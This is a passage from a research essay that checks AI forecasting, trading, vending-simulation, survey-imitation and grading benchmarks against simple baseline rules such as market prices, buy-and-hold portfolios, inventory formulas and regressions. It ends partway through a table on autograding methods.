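| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest gap as 0.26 points per question (p = .935). The table's interval for that season is estimated from the p-value. The two teams were about equal on these questions, but the interval doesn't exclude a real lead of several points for either side. The improvement since mid-2025 is much too large to be due to chance.

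Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer 2026, compared with nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than the team of ten bots, probably because the weak bots made the combined forecast less accurate.

How a bot uses its model also affects how well it forecasts. Metaculus runs its own bots, which use a short prompt and a news search to make five forecasts and then combine them. The best of these bots came second out of 96 in spring 2025, but 18th out of 173 a year later. By then, hobbyists and companies had built more elaborate systems that produced better forecasts from the models.

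FutureEval doesn't answer the question about market prices. Hiding the professionals' forecasts prevents bots from copying them, but a bot with web search could still find a prediction market on the same event. The score also compares bots only with people, so it can't show whether either side beat a simple rule. In spring 2026, 67% of the yes/no questions ended in "no". A forecaster who knew this and gave "yes" a 33% chance every time would have had a Brier score of about .22. That is a weak baseline, though better than always saying 50%. The professionals' probabilities are a far stronger baseline, and matching them is impressive even without a comparison with the market.

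### Simple rules for questions without a price

ForecastBench's dataset questions have no market price, but they have historical data. Simple rules that use only this data could serve the same purpose as the price does in the other half of the benchmark.

For the protests in Niger, the rule could be the share of past months in which the number rose by at least 10%. For a series that drifts without a clear pattern, the rule could use the latest value and past volatility. Suppose an exchange rate is 1.10 and the question is whether it will be above 1.12 in 30 days. If daily changes are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.005, the change over 30 days has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √30, or about 0.027. The target is 0.73 standard deviations away, so the chance that the rate will be above it is about 23%. The same calculation gives 7% for a week and 42% for a year. A short script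 could apply this method to thousands of questions.

Such rules matter because the AI systems' lead over superforecasters is widest on dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute says language models may have an advantage there because the questions reward looking up data and working out base rates. A formula has the same advantage. The Institute's July announcement gives no score for a formula, although the Ecosyste.ms listing of the benchmark's code, *forecastbench*, includes a folder for naive and dummy forecasters. Without such a score, the parity claim doesn't show how much of the AI systems' success on these questions a simple rule could match.

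Research on ordinary time series gives reason to expect language models and market prices to have similar accuracy. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes ARIMA, an old method that predicts the next value from recent values and recent errors, as a strong baseline that needs little computation. Language models that work from a prompt alone can be less accurate than statistical methods, and small changes in the input can alter their forecasts. In work on long-range forecasts, a well-tuned linear model matched many far more complicated neural networks.

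*LEAF* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests 16 language models, including recent versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, on subjects such as weather, electricity and share prices. Its baselines include repeating the last value, using the historical average, and two models trained specially on time series. Each forecast uses the previous 14 days of data to predict the next three or seven days. This short window suits the last-value rule but excludes data from the same week a year earlier, which could give a better simple forecast for weather and electricity.

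Superforecasters may also be the wrong benchmark for some of these questions. Good Judgment notes that nobody would hire a team of them to predict a city's temperature next month, because weather models already do that. A language model's temperature forecast should therefore have to beat the weather model's.

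## Which benchmarks of AI decisions leave out strong simple baselines?

Recent trading benchmarks usually compare language models with buying and holding shares. Two well-known benchmarks in which a model runs a simulated vending machine compare the model with people but not with a simple rule. At least one large medical study also compares models only with people. Where researchers have included a strong simple rule, most language models have not beaten it, although OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recently beat a textbook rule by a wide margin.

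### Portfolios that need no forecasts

A buy-and-hold investor buys shares at the start and keeps them. Often the investor buys an index fund that holds each company in proportion to its total market value. An equal-weight portfolio splits the money equally among the stocks, so it is the investing equivalent of a unit-weighted rule. Neither portfolio requires a forecast.

The choice of baseline can change who wins. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had language models replay the year 2020 on 56 large American stocks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%, more than the 17.2% gain of a fund tracking the S&P 500 but much less than the 40.1% gain of an equal-weight portfolio of the 56 stocks. The list contains companies that are large today, which favours firms that did well after 2020. Because of this survivorship bias, someone picking stocks at random from the list would probably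 have beaten the index too.

### Ten models in the Chinese stock market

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave each of ten language models a million simulated yuan to trade stocks in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. The test, KTD-FIN, ran from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. The models saw only past prices and trading volumes, with company names and dates disguised, and they paid trading costs. The researchers ran each model several times and reported the median return. They also tested 18 conventional models trained on earlier years of price data.

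| Portfolio | Total return |
|---|---|
| Best of the 18 conventional models (a neural network) | +86.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, the best language model | +85.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% |
| CSI 300 index, buy and hold | +36.9% |
| Linear formula, one of the 18 | +29.6% |
| Kimi K2.6, the worst language model | −24.2% |

Five of the ten language models beat the index. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues split each return into the part that all the stocks shared, the part that came from styles such as favouring recent winners, and the part that came from choosing individual stocks. Qwen gained 41.8 points from the shared part and 29.2 from styles, but lost 0.7 from its choice of stocks. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model whose stock choices made money, and they added 0.2 points. Kimi lost 77.8 points from its stock choices.

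Qwen's three parts add up to 70.3% rather than 85.3%, probably because they sum daily returns without compounding them. They are also averages over runs, not medians. Measured this way, the index gained roughly 35% and GPT-5.5 36.9%, so GPT-5.5's lead over the index almost disappears when its runs are averaged.

Luck could also explain Qwen's lead. Its information ratio, the average lead over the index divided by the standard deviation of that lead, was 0.48. If this is a yearly figure, as is usual, the lead over 27 months is only about 0.7 standard errors from zero. At the same ratio, the lead would have to last about 17 years in total to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

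A test in one market over one period can show how models behave, such as how often they trade and which styles they favour, because those patterns come from hundreds of daily decisions. It can't reliably rank the models by profit. The index also rose over the period, so the test provides little evidence of how they would perform during a long fall in prices.

The investment writer Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, concludes from these results that AI is still some way from improving stock picking. That is fair for models that see only prices, but the test didn't give them news or company reports, where their ability to read text might help.

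### Shorter and longer tests

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *StockBench*, let 13 language models trade 20 large American stocks from March to June 2025 using prices, company data and news. An equal-weight buy-and-hold portfolio gained 0.4%. According to the abstract, most models struggled to beat this portfolio, but eight of the 13 had higher returns in the results table. The best led by only about 2 points, and the models paid no trading costs. In KTD-FIN, the models' yearly turnover was 14 to 101 times the value of their portfolios. With that turnover, a charge of 0.1% of the value traded would cost about 0.5 to 3 points over StockBench's 82 trading days, so realistic costs could remove the lead.

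The result also depended on the months tested. All of the models did worse than the passive portfolio between January and April 2025, when the market fell, and outperformed it between May and August, when the market rose. GPT-OSS-120B moved from last place to first between the two periods.

Language models have done worse in longer tests. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called FINSABER and uses it to recheck two published trading systems that run on language models, FinMem and FinAgent. Their developers had tested each system on five or six stocks for six months.

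The researchers first repeated one of FinMem's original tests, on Tesla shares. FinMem's developers had reported a gain of 61.8%, but the reruns gained 19.9% with GPT-4o mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o. Both reruns still beat holding the shares, which fell by about 20% in those months. On Microsoft shares, however, buy-and-hold gained 21.2%, while FinMem lost 7.1% with one model and gained 12.8% with the other.

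Li and colleagues then tested both systems on data from 2004 to 2024. To remove survivorship bias, they chose stocks from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock market. With five randomly chosen stocks, buy-and-hold had a Sharpe ratio (the average return above cash divided by how much returns fluctuate) of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Buy-and-hold also did better in years when the market rose by at least 20% (0.61, against 0.12 for FinAgent) and in years when it fell by at least 20% (−0.28, against −0.38).

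FinAgent had the highest yearly return when the stocks were recent winners, 13.95% against 9.92% for buy-and-hold, but its Sharpe ratio was lower there too. The language models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

### Three markets and 91 runs

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, tested newer models in three very different markets. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, made trading decisions every five trading days, and Wang compared them with two passive portfolios and five textbook trading rules. One of these rules, trend following, buys and sells when a stock's recent average price crosses its longer-run average. The table gives total returns, using the models' average results when company names and dates were disguised.

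| Portfolio | 2026, rising market | 2022, falling market | 2020, crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model | +8.1% | +1.4% | +25.4% |
| Worst language model | −0.6% | −8.4% | +0.9% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Equal weights, 56 stocks | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend following | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Buying new 20-day highs | −6.5% | −15.1% | +27.6% |

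Trend following beat every model in 2026 and 2020, but the best of five rules will look good partly by luck, and the rule that bought new highs lost money in 2026. The passive portfolios are a safer comparison because nobody had to choose them from several options after seeing the results.

The models beat both passive portfolios in 2022, mainly because they held a lot of cash. On average, they had 44% of their money in stocks that year and 57% in 2026. A portfolio with 57% in the S&P 500 fund and the rest in cash would have gained about 6.9% in 2026, even if the cash earned no interest, while the models' 16 runs gained about 5.5% on average. This fixed mix is one of the simplest baselines in trading, but few benchmarks include it.

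Wang makes this correction more thoroughly, using a regression to estimate what each run would have earned from its exposure to the market and to common styles. None of the 91 runs, with names disguised or visible, earned significantly more than that. A single year is too short to detect modest skill, but the average difference from the estimate over all the runs was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also compared the models' trades with versions that replaced each stock with a random one from the same industry. The models' trades ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill.

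A benchmark also needs repeated runs. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

### How the future gets into a test of the past

Most trading benchmarks are backtests, which replay past markets, so they are vulnerable to look-ahead leakage.

Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, which can let a rule trade on news before it is published. American markets close at 4 p.m., for example, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. appears to be available before the close. Wang tested a rule that bought a stock after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date, but lost 0.07% when it could trade only after publication, at the next morning's price.

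The model's memory is harder to control. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, with no data in the prompt. Its guesses had a rank correlation of .69 with the real movements. For periods after its training ended, the correlation was .25, which was not clearly different from zero.

Researchers try several defences:

- They can hide names and dates. When Zhu and colleagues showed one model real stock codes with price data, it recommended a company as a "defensive blue-chip", although nothing in the data described the business. When they hid the codes, it declined to trade in all 25 trials. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a critical review, warns that disguised data can still contain clues to the episode.
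- They can test only on dates after the model's training. StockBench does this, but its window gets less useful with every new model that has learned about those months. The same review adds that a model may do worse after its training date simply because the market changed.
- They can run the test live. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had models trade in real time for 50 days, which rules out memory of the outcomes. Fifty days is a short sample, though, and nobody can rerun them for a newer model.

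Another idea is to ask the model what it knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using multiple-choice questions on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest rate decisions. Some versions also asked the model whether it knew the answer or was guessing.

The benchmark's scoring removes the advantage of simple rules. Repeating last month's value gives the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts, so the score excludes those facts. Always answering that interest rates stayed the same is right in 78% of months, so rises, cuts and unchanged rates get equal weight. With these changes, a model that knows nothing scores about 27%.

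GPT-5 answered 76% of the remaining facts correctly but reported knowing only 38% of all the facts. When it reported not knowing, it was still right 61% of the time. Telling it to answer as if on a past date cut how often it reported already knowing the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3.3 70B instead overstated its knowledge. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021, but it still reported knowing facts from as late as early 2023. Its developer gives December 2023 as the end of its training data.

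These models are older than today's best, but the results are a good reason not to rely on asking a model what it knows or telling it to forget. Leakage is less of a problem when the language model loses. Li and colleagues' models could have remembered prices from most of the two decades, and buy-and-hold still did better.

### Running a simulated business

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees. Some runs of the best models beat the human baseline. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a newer version that adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests, and scores each model by its bank balance after a simulated year. Its developer, Andon Labs, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. Neither comparison shows whether a short restocking script would earn more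 than the language model.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) did include such a script. Its simulation, built from real sales records, has 20 vending machines, one warehouse and 1,372 products. Each model starts with 40,000 yuan and runs the business for 180 simulated days.

The script uses a textbook formula from inventory control. If a drink earns a profit of 1 yuan when it sells and costs 0.25 yuan in storage and waste when it doesn't, the best stock level is enough to meet demand 80% of the time (1 ÷ 1.25). If demand between deliveries averages 50 drinks with a standard deviation of 10, the formula gives a stock of about 58. The script estimates demand from the last 30 days, restocks weekly and adjusts prices by trial and error. It uses only information that was also available to the language models.

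| Manager | Final net assets, thousands of yuan |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Inventory script | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the script in all three of its runs, with an average profit about 58% higher. The other four models lost to the script in all 12 of their runs. GPT-6.1 Sol's computing costs come to roughly $240 per run, which is small compared with the extra profit of 98,000 yuan. This is one of the clearest cases of a language model adding skill over a strong simple rule.

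The script may not be the best simple rule, though. Fuller machines attract more customers in the simulation, but the formula as described doesn't account for this. GPT-6.1 Sol kept its shelves 89% full on average, compared with 65% for the script. A version of the script with higher stock targets might close part of the gap. The comparison also covers only one simulated world, with three runs per model.

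### Answering a survey in someone's place

Some researchers use language models as synthetic survey respondents, giving a model a description of a person and asking it to answer as that person would. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 37 models against a real survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their work. The models received profiles of 100 of these employees, with up to 11 facts such as age, education and job level.

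A score from 0 to 1 measured how closely a set of answers matched the patterns in the real survey, including how often people chose each answer and how strongly answers to different questions were related. The researchers compared the models with five statistical methods that don't use a language model. The most important is a Gaussian copula, which measures the same patterns in real answers and generates invented respondents whose answers follow them.

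The statistical methods matched or beat the language models when fitted to all 263 people, including the 100 whose answers they were supposed to imitate. This gave them an unfair advantage, so the researchers also fitted the copula to only the other 163 people. It scored 0.82, effectively tied with the best language model at 0.81. The real answers of the 100 people scored 0.89.

The score favours the copula, because 70% of it depends on patterns that a copula reproduces by design. But the researchers found problems that don't depend on the score. A regression fitted to the synthetic answers predicted real people's answers worse than guessing the average for everyone, while a regression fitted to real answers explained 28% of the variance.

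The copula also had more information than the language models, because it used 163 completed questionnaires. A language model wouldn't improve this score for an organisation that already has those questionnaires. But an organisation without any can't fit a copula, so the result doesn't show whether a language model would be useful there.

### Ten benchmarks and their missing rules

The table lists ten recent benchmarks and studies. Three rows cover already familiar tests: Karger and colleagues' ForecastBench, the heart attack study by Wang, Wang and colleagues, and the newer version of Vending-Bench. The last column gives the result against the strongest simple method anyone has reported.

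| Source | Task | Comparators reported | Strongest cheap rule missing | Result against a simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Trading Chinese stocks | Index, 18 trained models | Equal weights | Five of ten models beat the index |
| Chen and colleagues | Trading 20 American stocks | Equal weights | Equal weights with part of the money in cash | Eight of 13 models beat equal weights, without costs |
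| Li and colleagues | Trading over two decades | Buy-and-hold, trading rules, trained models | None obvious | Buy-and-hold beat both systems on Sharpe ratio |
| Wang | Trading in three markets | Index, equal weights, five trading rules | None obvious | Trend following beat all six models in two markets |
| *Vending-Bench* | Running a vending machine | A human | Inventory script | None reported |
| Epoch AI | Running a vending machine for a year | Estimate of a strong human strategy | Inventory script | None reported |
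| Shi and colleagues | Running 20 vending machines | Inventory script | Script with higher stock targets | The script beat four of five models |
| Karger and colleagues | Forecasting world events | Superforecasters, market price | Copying the price in the prompt | 204 of 273 entries did no better than copying |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Recognising heart attacks | 20 cardiologists, other language models | Shortened HEART score | None reported |
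| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | Imitating survey respondents | Five statistical methods, real answers | None obvious | The copula tied with the best of 37 models |

The most obvious omission is to report no baseline at all. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed 75 papers that tested trading with language models, and only 47 (63%) compared the results with buy-and-hold or an index. Half of the tests deducted no trading costs, and the typical test covered 12 months. In 51 papers, the test period might have overlapped with the model's training, and 50 of those did not control for it.

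Zhang used language models to classify the papers, but a script checked that every classification came with a real quotation. A second check agreed on the baseline in 94% of the papers it covered. The papers come from a single curated collection, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Zhang also sells research tools for trading. Even so, leaving out an index's returns is hard to excuse, because anyone can look them up.

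A weak baseline can mislead more than a missing one, because it lets a model appear to win. The S&P 500 fund was a weak baseline in Wang's 2020 test because the models chose from companies that later did well. Buy-and-hold on a single stock can also be weak. When Tesla's shares were falling, any system that held fewer of them would have beaten buy-and-hold.

Other benchmarks compare models only with people. That comparison is useful if the model would replace a person, but people are often easier to beat than a formula. The professional forecasters in Metaculus's FutureEval are much harder to beat, but FutureEval still doesn't include the market price as a baseline.

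Finally, the baseline may have less information than the model, as in GPT-5's test on parole transcripts. If the model beats such a baseline, a formula given the same facts might still match it. Buy-and-hold uses no information about companies, so its wins over language models are strong evidence against them.

### Why benchmark authors leave simple rules out

For their purposes, some benchmarks don't seem to need a simple rule as a baseline. *Vending-Bench* gives models easy tasks over a long period to isolate their ability to stay coherent. A script doesn't lose coherence over time, so its score would not measure that ability. *LiveTradeBench* likewise presents trading as a way to assess models' intelligence beyond fixed tests. A benchmark that only ranks models could leave out a script without changing their order.

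That defence is reasonable as long as nobody uses the ranking to decide whether a model is worth deploying. But a ranking can also mislead readers about how skilled the models are. Adding one instruction about holding cash to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt reduced the share of its money in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, and Wang's other rule changes also affected how much stock the models held more than which stocks they chose. In a rising market, a ranking by profit would therefore put the models that kept less cash nearer the top, even if none of them could pick stocks.

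The time and effort needed to test simple rules are a poor reason to leave them out. Each of Zhu and colleagues' 18 conventional models took between five minutes and about four hours to train on one chip, while running a single language model three times took at least six hours. An index or an equal-weight portfolio takes a few lines of code.

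## How should a language model and a formula share the work?

Dawes wrote in 1979 that people are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". One of his examples was chess, where a grandmaster considers no more moves than an expert player but knows which ones to look at. If language models have the same strengths and weaknesses, a model should pick out the relevant information in a case and a formula should combine it. A model can also write the formula, handle only the cases that are hard for a cheaper method, or make a second prediction to average with the formula's.

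### Coding text for an existing formula

Medical risk scores offer a simple test of Dawes's claim because the formula already exists. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* tested 11 models on 30 simulated outpatient cases. Each model had to find the patient's risk factors, estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease with a European equation called SCORE2, and put the patient in one of three risk categories. Three cardiologists set the correct answers.

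All the models found the standard risk factors almost perfectly, scoring .97 to .99 out of 1. They did much worse at choosing the final category. The best model, GPT-4o, scored .69 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement with the cardiologists and 1 means full agreement, and 10 of the 11 models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. The .69 is uncertain (.44 to .84) because there were only 30 cases, but Dawes would have expected the models to be better at finding risk factors than at classifying risk.

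Newer or larger models may be able to do the arithmetic too. In *Clinical Risk Computation by Large Language Models Using Validated Risk Scores*, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed almost perfectly with the reference values for most of five scores on 100 generated notes, though every model tested had trouble with the complicated Framingham score. In *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis*, language models calculated EuroSCORE II, an estimate of the risk of dying after heart surgery, with a smaller average error than algorithms did. Because EuroSCORE II is itself an equation, the algorithms' errors must have come from their inputs, their code or the reference values.

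These studies test whether a model can reproduce a score, not whether the score predicts patient outcomes. A model that calculates SCORE2 without error predicts outcomes exactly as well as SCORE2 does. The benefit is saved staff time, since Roeschl and colleagues describe the usual process, in which doctors pick the variables out of the records by hand, as slow and prone to error.

The effect of coding errors depends on how common the predictor is. Suppose a model misreads a yes/no predictor in 5% of cases, at random. If half the patients have the feature, the model's coding correlates .90 with the truth, and a validity of .40 falls to .36. If only 5% of patients have it, half the cases the model marks "yes" are false alarms. The correlation with the truth is then .67, and the validity falls to .27. A hospital should check the coding of rare predictors separately, because high overall accuracy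 can hide this loss.

### Fitting a regression to a model's judgment

A formula can also use the language model's whole judgment as an input. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Quantitative LLM Judges* with models that rate the quality of AI-written text. The model writes its reasons and a score. A program converts the reasons into an embedding, and a regression uses the embedding and the score to predict the rating a person gave.

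Sahoo and colleagues fitted the regression to 859 human ratings of summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. They used two small judges, Prometheus 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Judge | Squared error, alone | Squared error, with regression | Correlation, alone | Correlation, with regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | 6.35 | 2.63 | .32 | .32 |
| Llama | 4.70 | 2.70 | .28 | .23 |

The regression cut the error by 43% to 59% but ranked the summaries no better. It mainly corrected the level and spread of the scores, which a much simpler rule could also do. If a prediction's correlation with the outcome is r, its mean squared error is at least (1 − r²) times the outcome's variance. Applying this to the Llama row shows that the variance of the human ratings is at most about 2.8. Giving every summary the average human rating would have produced an error equal to that variance, which is far lower than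 either judge's error alone and close to the regression's. Sahoo and colleagues did not report this baseline.

The method helped more on some other data. On a set of chatbot answers, the correlations rose from about .2 to .3. When Llama had to pick the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error, a version of the method raised its accuracy from 62% to 80%. On another set of pairs, the method was right 64% of the time, compared with 71% when Llama simply compared the two answers.

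Regressions on text embeddings can do poorly on cases outside the range of their training data, and ordinary cross-validation can miss this. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) reanalysed a study that used written descriptions of 777 diseases to predict how severe people would rate them. When a random third of the diseases was held out, the predictions correlated about .7 with the actual ratings. When the most severe or the least severe third was held out instead, the predictions were badly wrong and the average trend reversed. This happens because the regression predicts a new case from similar texts it has already seen.

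They also predicted brain activity from sentences whose only information was a trial number, such as "This is trial 1". The correlation was about .6 with random held-out trials but zero in the stricter test, because the regression had only learned that neighbouring measurements are alike.

Leaving out one end of the outcome range is a harsh test for any regression, but an organisation can easily create the same situation, for example by fitting a model to mild cases and then using it in a crisis. Named predictors with known signs are safer in that situation because a person can check that more past convictions still raise the estimate. They don't have to be much less accurate, since the prison messages Nath and colleagues studied kept their predictive power after a model had sorted them into a few defined classes.

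### Writing the rule

In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes/no questions for a task and answer them for each case. A logistic regression set the weights. A program then showed Claude the mistakes and the questions that contributed least, and Claude replaced those questions. They repeated this for up to 15 rounds, with 400 labelled cases for fitting and 100 for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three splits.

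| Task | Claude judges directly | Claude's questions and a regression | Word counts and a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 89.7 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| Emotion in an online comment | 38.7 | 41.0 | 31.3 |
| Credit risk | 50.7 | 69.0 | 62.3 |

The difference on emotions is too small to mean much in tests this small. The formula clearly helped on credit. Claude's direct judgments were no better than chance because it called 81% of applicants risky when only half were, but with the regression it contributed to a usable rule.

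Most of the final credit questions were cut-offs on columns the bank already had, such as whether the share of revolving credit in use was above 40%. A few lines of code could apply these, so Claude was useful for writing the questions but not needed to answer them. Butler and colleagues also did not fit a regression to the original credit columns, so it isn't clear that Claude's questions beat what a bank's analyst could do in an afternoon.

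With more data, one model can propose the predictors and another can code them. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (Barlier and Skrlj, 2026), GPT-5.4 proposed about 90 predictors at a time, such as how detailed a book review is on a four-level scale. The much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano coded them for 60,000 to 80,000 rows, and boosted trees combined the best ones with the ordinary columns. After each round, GPT-5.4 received pairs of cases that the trees had ranked in the wrong order and proposed predictors to separate them.

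On crowdfunding projects and book reviews, these predictors improved the trees more than word counts or embeddings did. On programming questions, embeddings were slightly better. Using all three gave the highest AUROC on every dataset, so the named predictors missed some information that word counts or embeddings captured. Showing GPT-5.4 the errors mainly reduced the number of rounds needed. On book reviews, three rounds with this feedback matched 15 rounds without it, but after 15 rounds the advantage was only about .005 in AUROC.

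A model can also do all its work before the first real case arrives. In *Long Text to Predictive Features* (2026), a language model writes code that turns long documents into predictors. The finished code runs in milliseconds without the model, so it is strictly a mechanical rule. On all four datasets, it had the highest AUROC of the methods compared. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues restrict the rule further by allowing only equal weights, because staff often apply clinical scores under time pressure and unequal weights would require a calculator.

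Without labelled cases, a language model could still supply the sign of each predictor once, for a unit-weighted rule. A specialist can check ten signs in a few minutes, but not thousands of separate judgments.

A model that can run code can fit the baseline itself. Claude had no tools in Garnelo and Czarnecki's test on unnamed columns. With tools, it could have fitted a logistic regression to the same rows, submitted the regression's predictions, and matched its score. Researchers who test such an agent against a regression therefore need to record how it made its predictions. The agent adds skill only if it builds a better formula than the standard one or improves on the formula's answers when it changes them.

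### Passing on the uncertain cases

In a cascade, a cheap method handles every case first and passes on those where its confidence is low. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested cascades for grading text. Their cheap methods were two "decision models", Jev and Decider, which read a text and return a probability for each permitted answer but generate no text. They compared these with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks with human grades.

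The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long, but they were rarely clearly better. In the main test, Jev was significantly ahead in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly behind in 4. Decider was ahead in 8 and behind in 5.

On some of the data, even simpler rules did as well. On one set of chatbot replies, always giving the same grade matched the human grade 60% of the time. Jev and all three language models did worse (39% to 55%), and Decider reached 63% at best. On another set, a rule that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was 68% accurate, and no judge was significantly more accurate.

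A cascade can save money without improving accuracy much. Suppose a language model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases, and a cheap model is confident about 600 of them and right on 540 of those. If the language model's 200 mistakes are spread evenly, 120 fall among the 600 confident cases, where the cheap model makes only 60. Letting the cheap model decide those cases raises the total from 800 to 860. But if those cases are also easy for the language model and it makes only 65 mistakes on them, the total rises to just 805. Either way, the language model reads 400 cases instead of 1,000.

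Rao and Callison-Burch's results look like the second version. On Jev's 84 most confident mistakes on graded scales, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were unrelated. For Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Some of these shared mistakes may reflect doubtful human grades, since raters had disagreed on many of those cases.

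As a result, no cascade with the cheaper language models beat the best single judge's accuracy by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the test cases. With thresholds chosen on separate cases, the largest gain in the main test was 1.5 points. However, a Jev-first cascade that matched the best language model cost less than half as much on seven of the nine test sets.

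All these judges read the same text. If a formula used administrative records and a language model read a parole transcript, their mistakes might overlap less because they would have different evidence, and a cascade could gain more. The outcomes here were also human grades, so the size of the gain might not carry over to predicting later events such as rearrest.

### Averaging two predictions

Averaging also works best when two methods make different mistakes. In hiring, Kuncel and colleagues' stricter estimates of the correlation with job performance are .28 for experts and .40 for the formula. If the experts' and the formula's errors were independent, their predictions would correlate only .11 with each other (.28 × .40). The table shows how well two kinds of average would predict job performance.

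| Correlation between experts and formula | Equal weights | Formula weighted three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| .11 (independent errors) | .46 | .45 |
| .50 | .39 | .41 |
| .80 | .36 | .38 |

The formula alone reaches .40. An equal average of the formula's and the model's predictions clearly beats it when their errors are independent, but falls slightly below it when the predictions correlate .5, because the weaker predictor then adds more error than information. Giving the formula more weight reduces this loss. With some labelled cases, a regression on the two predictions can set the weights, and it needs few cases because it estimates only one relative weight.

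Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) used a regression of this kind in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. Neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models read two versions of a study's abstract and chose the one with the real results. Each judge's confidence was one input to the regression, with a plus or minus sign depending on which abstract the judge chose. Adding a human improved all seven possible teams of language models, although the humans were slightly less accurate than the models.

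The combination worked because confident answers were more often right and because people and models found different questions hard. The three models resembled one another more than they resembled the people. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Yáñez and colleagues expect people to add less as models improve.

Language models from different companies may be too similar for averaging to help. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median verdict of several judges, and it was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge's.

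### Letting the model override the formula

An override replaces the formula's prediction in selected cases, so it helps only if someone can tell which predictions to replace. Otherwise it can do more harm than good, as Rao and Callison-Burch's data on essays by English learners show. Decider matched the human grade on 47% of judgments and Gemini on 30%. Gemini was right on 9% of the judgments that Decider got wrong, and on 53% of those that Decider got right. In every 100 judgments, always letting Gemini override Decider would correct about 5 mistakes and create about 22. Decider's confidence was barely better than chance at showing when it needed help, with an AUROC of .52 for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

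ForecastBench is a larger test, in which forecasters who see a market price can keep it or change it. In the typical language model run, the changes made the forecasts worse overall than copying the price would have, while the superforecasters improved on the price in their single round.

Limiting the size of a language model's overrides limits the damage they can do. A model with no extra information that may move a calibrated formula's probability by at most 5 percentage points can worsen the expected Brier score by no more than .0025 per case. But the limit also means that a model that spots a decisive fact that the formula omits can hardly use it. An organisation could keep the limit for ordinary cases and lift it for a short list of such facts written in advance, such as a patient's decision to stop treatment. This follows Grove and Meehl's advice to clinicians, with a list in place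 of personal judgment.

### Where splitting the task made things worse

Splitting a task does not always help. In Butler and colleagues' study, Claude did better on news stories when it simply named the topic. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found a similar result for grading. It tested five language models on work that experts had also scored, comparing a single prompt containing the full grading instructions with four methods that used more structure or tuning.

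Two of the methods resemble a formula. In "criteria decomposition", a language model breaks the instructions into smaller criteria, another model scores each one, and a program adds the scores using fitted weights. In "list of items", the model checks for one required element at a time, and a program counts how many are present. The table gives the average error as a share of the grading scale.

| Work graded | Model | Single prompt | Split method |
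|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (criteria) | GPT-4.1 | .134 | .136 |
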